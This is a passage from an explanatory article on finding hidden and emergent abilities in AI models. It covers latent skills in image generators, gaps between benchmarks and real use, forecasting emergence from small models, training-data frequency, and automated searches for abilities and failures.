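3. They changed the generator's internal activity directly, adding the component that corresponded to blue.

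With the ordinary prompt, some of the five generators made small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Both unusual methods worked in all five from about 6,000 steps. So for about 2,000 steps, every generator could make small blue circles but failed to when given the ordinary prompt.

The unusual methods failed before about 6,000 steps, which suggests that they depended on a change in the generators rather than supplying the missing ability themselves. Core Francisco Park and colleagues conclude that a generator first learns to separate the two properties and only later learns to connect the prompt with them. To support this, they put the prompt-processing part of a finished generator into earlier versions. The ordinary prompt then began to work at about the same point in training as the unusual methods.

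The researchers found the same gap with photographs of celebrities. The training data included no women wearing hats. After two million training steps, the generator still produced women without hats when prompted for a woman wearing a hat, but the researchers could make it add the hat by changing its internal activity. When the attributes were gender and smiling instead, ordinary prompts eventually worked.

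Captions can widen the gap. People rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so a generator may learn that red is part of what a strawberry is, and a prompt for a yellow strawberry may produce a red one. To imitate this, the researchers deleted the word "red" from half of the captions for red triangles and then asked for a blue triangle. Exaggerating the colour worked every time after about 1,000 training steps, while the ordinary prompt still failed in three of five generators after 2,000.

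Apart from the celebrity faces, the study used tiny pictures with two or three properties, and the researchers knew exactly which ability to look for. They could also change the generators' internal activity, which ordinary users of a commercial system cannot do. But users can exaggerate or reword a prompt, and rewording alone got GPT-4o to locate many more photographs.

Hidden abilities also make forecasts less reliable. Scores from ordinary prompts depend on both the model's ability and how easily the prompt elicits it. If those scores stay flat as model size increases, the models could lack the ability, or the prompt could be failing to elicit it.

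### Tasks that nobody has written down

So far, researchers have made every forecast by scoring smaller models on a task, fitting a curve to the scores and extending it. They can't do this for an ability if nobody has defined a task that tests it.

A good forecast of loss does not show which abilities will improve, because loss is an average over all the training data. It might fall by 1% because a model has become slightly better at grammar everywhere, or much better at reading old ledgers, which make up a tiny part of the data. Barak argues that even someone who could predict a model's loss precisely might not be able to predict which new tasks it would solve.

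Tests are missing for some things that people do every day. Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, analysed 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which users of Microsoft's Copilot uploaded an image. They sorted these conversations and 866 tasks from published multimodal benchmarks by the abilities each required.

| What the task required | Share of conversations | Share of benchmark tasks |
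|---|---|---|
| Recognising something and reasoning about it | 8.1% | 25% |
| Applying knowledge and writing a text | 8.4% | 1.8% |
| Recognising something and writing code | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning and writing code | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Benchmarks mostly test whether a model can produce a short, definite answer from an image, but users often want a finished product, such as a report based on a document or a working web interface based on a sketch. Only five benchmark tasks fall in the last two rows of the table, and these mostly involve redrawing a chart or making small changes to existing code.

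The figures are approximate. To protect privacy, language models classified the conversations from short summaries, without the images. People who checked 200 of the conversations judged that only 30% needed an image. Developers also have private tests that do not appear in the catalogue. Still, these gaps concern common requests, which anyone with access to the conversations can see and write tests for, whereas the conversations contain no record of uses that nobody has tried yet.

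### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

For tasks that do have a test, Snell and colleagues developed a way to forecast when models will start to improve, using only models that still score near chance. It rests on their finding that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the improvement begin in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the starting point further. They describe a model's score as

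$$\text{score} = A \max(E - \ell,\, 0) + B$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss from its original training, $B$ is roughly the score from guessing, and $A$ is the rate of improvement. The score stays at $B$ until the loss falls below $E$, the point of emergence. The method then has three steps:

1. Take versions of a small model from different points in its training, and fine-tune each on different amounts of data from the task.
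2. Fit a curve, $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$, that describes how the point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$. The other letters are constants.
3. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without any fine-tuning.

The researchers made forecasts from a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was close to the true point of emergence. They then left out the more advanced versions of the small model to find out how early a forecast would still have worked. It worked with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the point of emergence for school mathematics and general knowledge, and with about half for common sense and grammar.

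These forecasts reach only a short way ahead. Wei notes that each model in Google's PaLM family had about eight times as many parameters as the next smaller one. With the same training data, that takes about eight times the computation, so a forecast that reaches only four times the computation would not cover the next model in that family. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which reached about 1,000 times the computation but only for abilities that smaller models already showed.

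They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored almost zero. They forecast that a model of the same kind would begin to solve these problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model has only 70 billion parameters.

The method requires a test, training examples for it, and several versions of the model saved during its training, which few outsiders have. Snell and colleagues used only text models, and they do not know why fine-tuning helps. It may speed up the learning of a new ability or bring out one that is already there. The work on Vision Banana, the fine-tuned image generator, left the same question open. If fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, it could also be used to search for hidden ones.

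### Estimating abilities from the training data

Another approach starts with the model's training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts from existing tests, mostly objects such as a goldfish but also scenes and actions. They counted how often each appeared in five public training datasets. A picture counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-recognition program found it in the picture. Checking both mattered because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, the picture and its caption had none of the concepts in common.

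The researchers then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including versions of CLIP and various image generators. On average, performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pictures that show the concept, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If a model recognises a bird species 40% of the time after training on 1,000 pictures of it, and 50% after 10,000, it would need 100,000 pictures to reach 60%.

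The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures, so it does not depend on near-copies in the training data. It also held for models trained entirely on artificial pictures and captions.

To test models where they were expected to be weakest, researchers collected pictures of 290 concepts that were rare in all the training datasets they studied, such as eggnog and the worm snake. The 40 versions of CLIP they tested were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for more capable versions. Models whose training data are secret also did worse on the rare concepts. The five public datasets resemble one another in which concepts are common, so a person without access to a developer's data could use public data to make a rough guess about which concepts a model will handle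 poorly.

This probably applies to geolocation. One of the tests the researchers used was to identify the country where a photograph was taken. If the web has many more pictures labelled "France" than "Chad", models should locate French photographs better, which fits the advantage later studies found for North America and Western Europe.

Counting concepts in the training data is much less useful for predicting what a model can do with them. OpenAI could have counted the cats and the sketches in DALL·E's training data and still not have known that it could turn a photograph of a cat into a sketch. To predict that, OpenAI would have had to search for pictures that show the same thing in two styles, which means already suspecting the ability. The counts also can't be used to predict when an ability will suddenly appear. Pictures with writing on them were plentiful throughout the training of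 the CLIP models that learned to read, but the ability appeared only after 200 million examples.

### Having one model test another

If people cannot think of enough tests, a model might propose more. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave one language model, which they call the scientist, the job of inventing tasks for another, the subject. The process runs in a loop:

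1. The scientist receives a sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new kind, written as a program with instructions and a way to score the answers.
2. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
4. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. Those it solves consistently go on record as abilities, and those it fails consistently as failures.

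With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at a cost of about 10 US cents each. The tasks ranged from cipher puzzles to legal questions. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out a sequence of three arithmetic operations.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though the automatic scores were slightly too high and less reliable on very difficult tasks, where a new ability would matter most.

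One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks doubtful. GPT-4o was asked to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views, and it described a pyramid. Read literally, the front view is 7 units high, with a 3-unit triangle on top of a 4-unit square, but the side view is 5 units high. No object fits both views, and a plain pyramid fits neither. Readers who accept the list of discoveries without checking it would credit GPT-4o with spatial reasoning that this example does not show.

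About a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not finished. The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist and invented the tasks. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echoes. Using several scientists, as Lu and colleagues recommend, would cover a wider range of tasks, but models trained on much the same web text may overlook the same kinds of task. All the tasks were in text and required a single answer, not a conversation.

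*Open Evaluation Agent* (2026) extends the idea to images and video with a system for testing generators. In each round, the system writes prompts for the generator and questions about the results, which a vision-language model answers. It then decides whether to try a wider range of scenes or more complex ones. This turns an open question, such as how well a generator handles reflections, into a series of small tests. The results are only as reliable as the vision-language model's answers, and such models sometimes describe things that are not there.

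### Searching for failures and searching for abilities

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a model to ask questions about photographs that another model would get wrong. A third model checked each question and answer. In simplified form, the reward for a question is

$$R = \Delta \cdot V \cdot (1 - C) - (1 - V)$$

where $V$ is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, $C$ is 1 if the other model answers correctly, and $\Delta$ is larger for questions unlike earlier ones. The questioner therefore earns a reward only for a valid question that the other model gets wrong, and it loses points for invalid ones.

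After training, 47.6% of the questioner's valid questions led the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B to a wrong answer, up from 32.2% before. The questions also covered 126 skills instead of 109, including some that none of the other methods had tested, such as detecting damage. Without the reward for variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner mostly repeated a few patterns, such as questions beginning "How many". In 75% of cases, human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge about whether an answer was wrong. That is modest for a yes-or-no verdict, so the exact failure rates are uncertain.

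The same questioner found failures less often in a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, where 29.4% of the questions exposed one. Larger questioners did better, which suggests that the method could keep up as models improve.

Reversing the method to search for abilities would be difficult because a right answer, unlike a wrong answer to a simple question, is interesting only if nobody expected it. The reward would therefore need some estimate of what the model should be unable to do. Jain and colleagues also require every question to have one clear answer, which rules out conversation, sketches and most of what users ask for.

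The choice of pictures also limits the search. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 everyday photographs, so no question about them could have revealed that Gemini can read a merchant's accounts from 1758.
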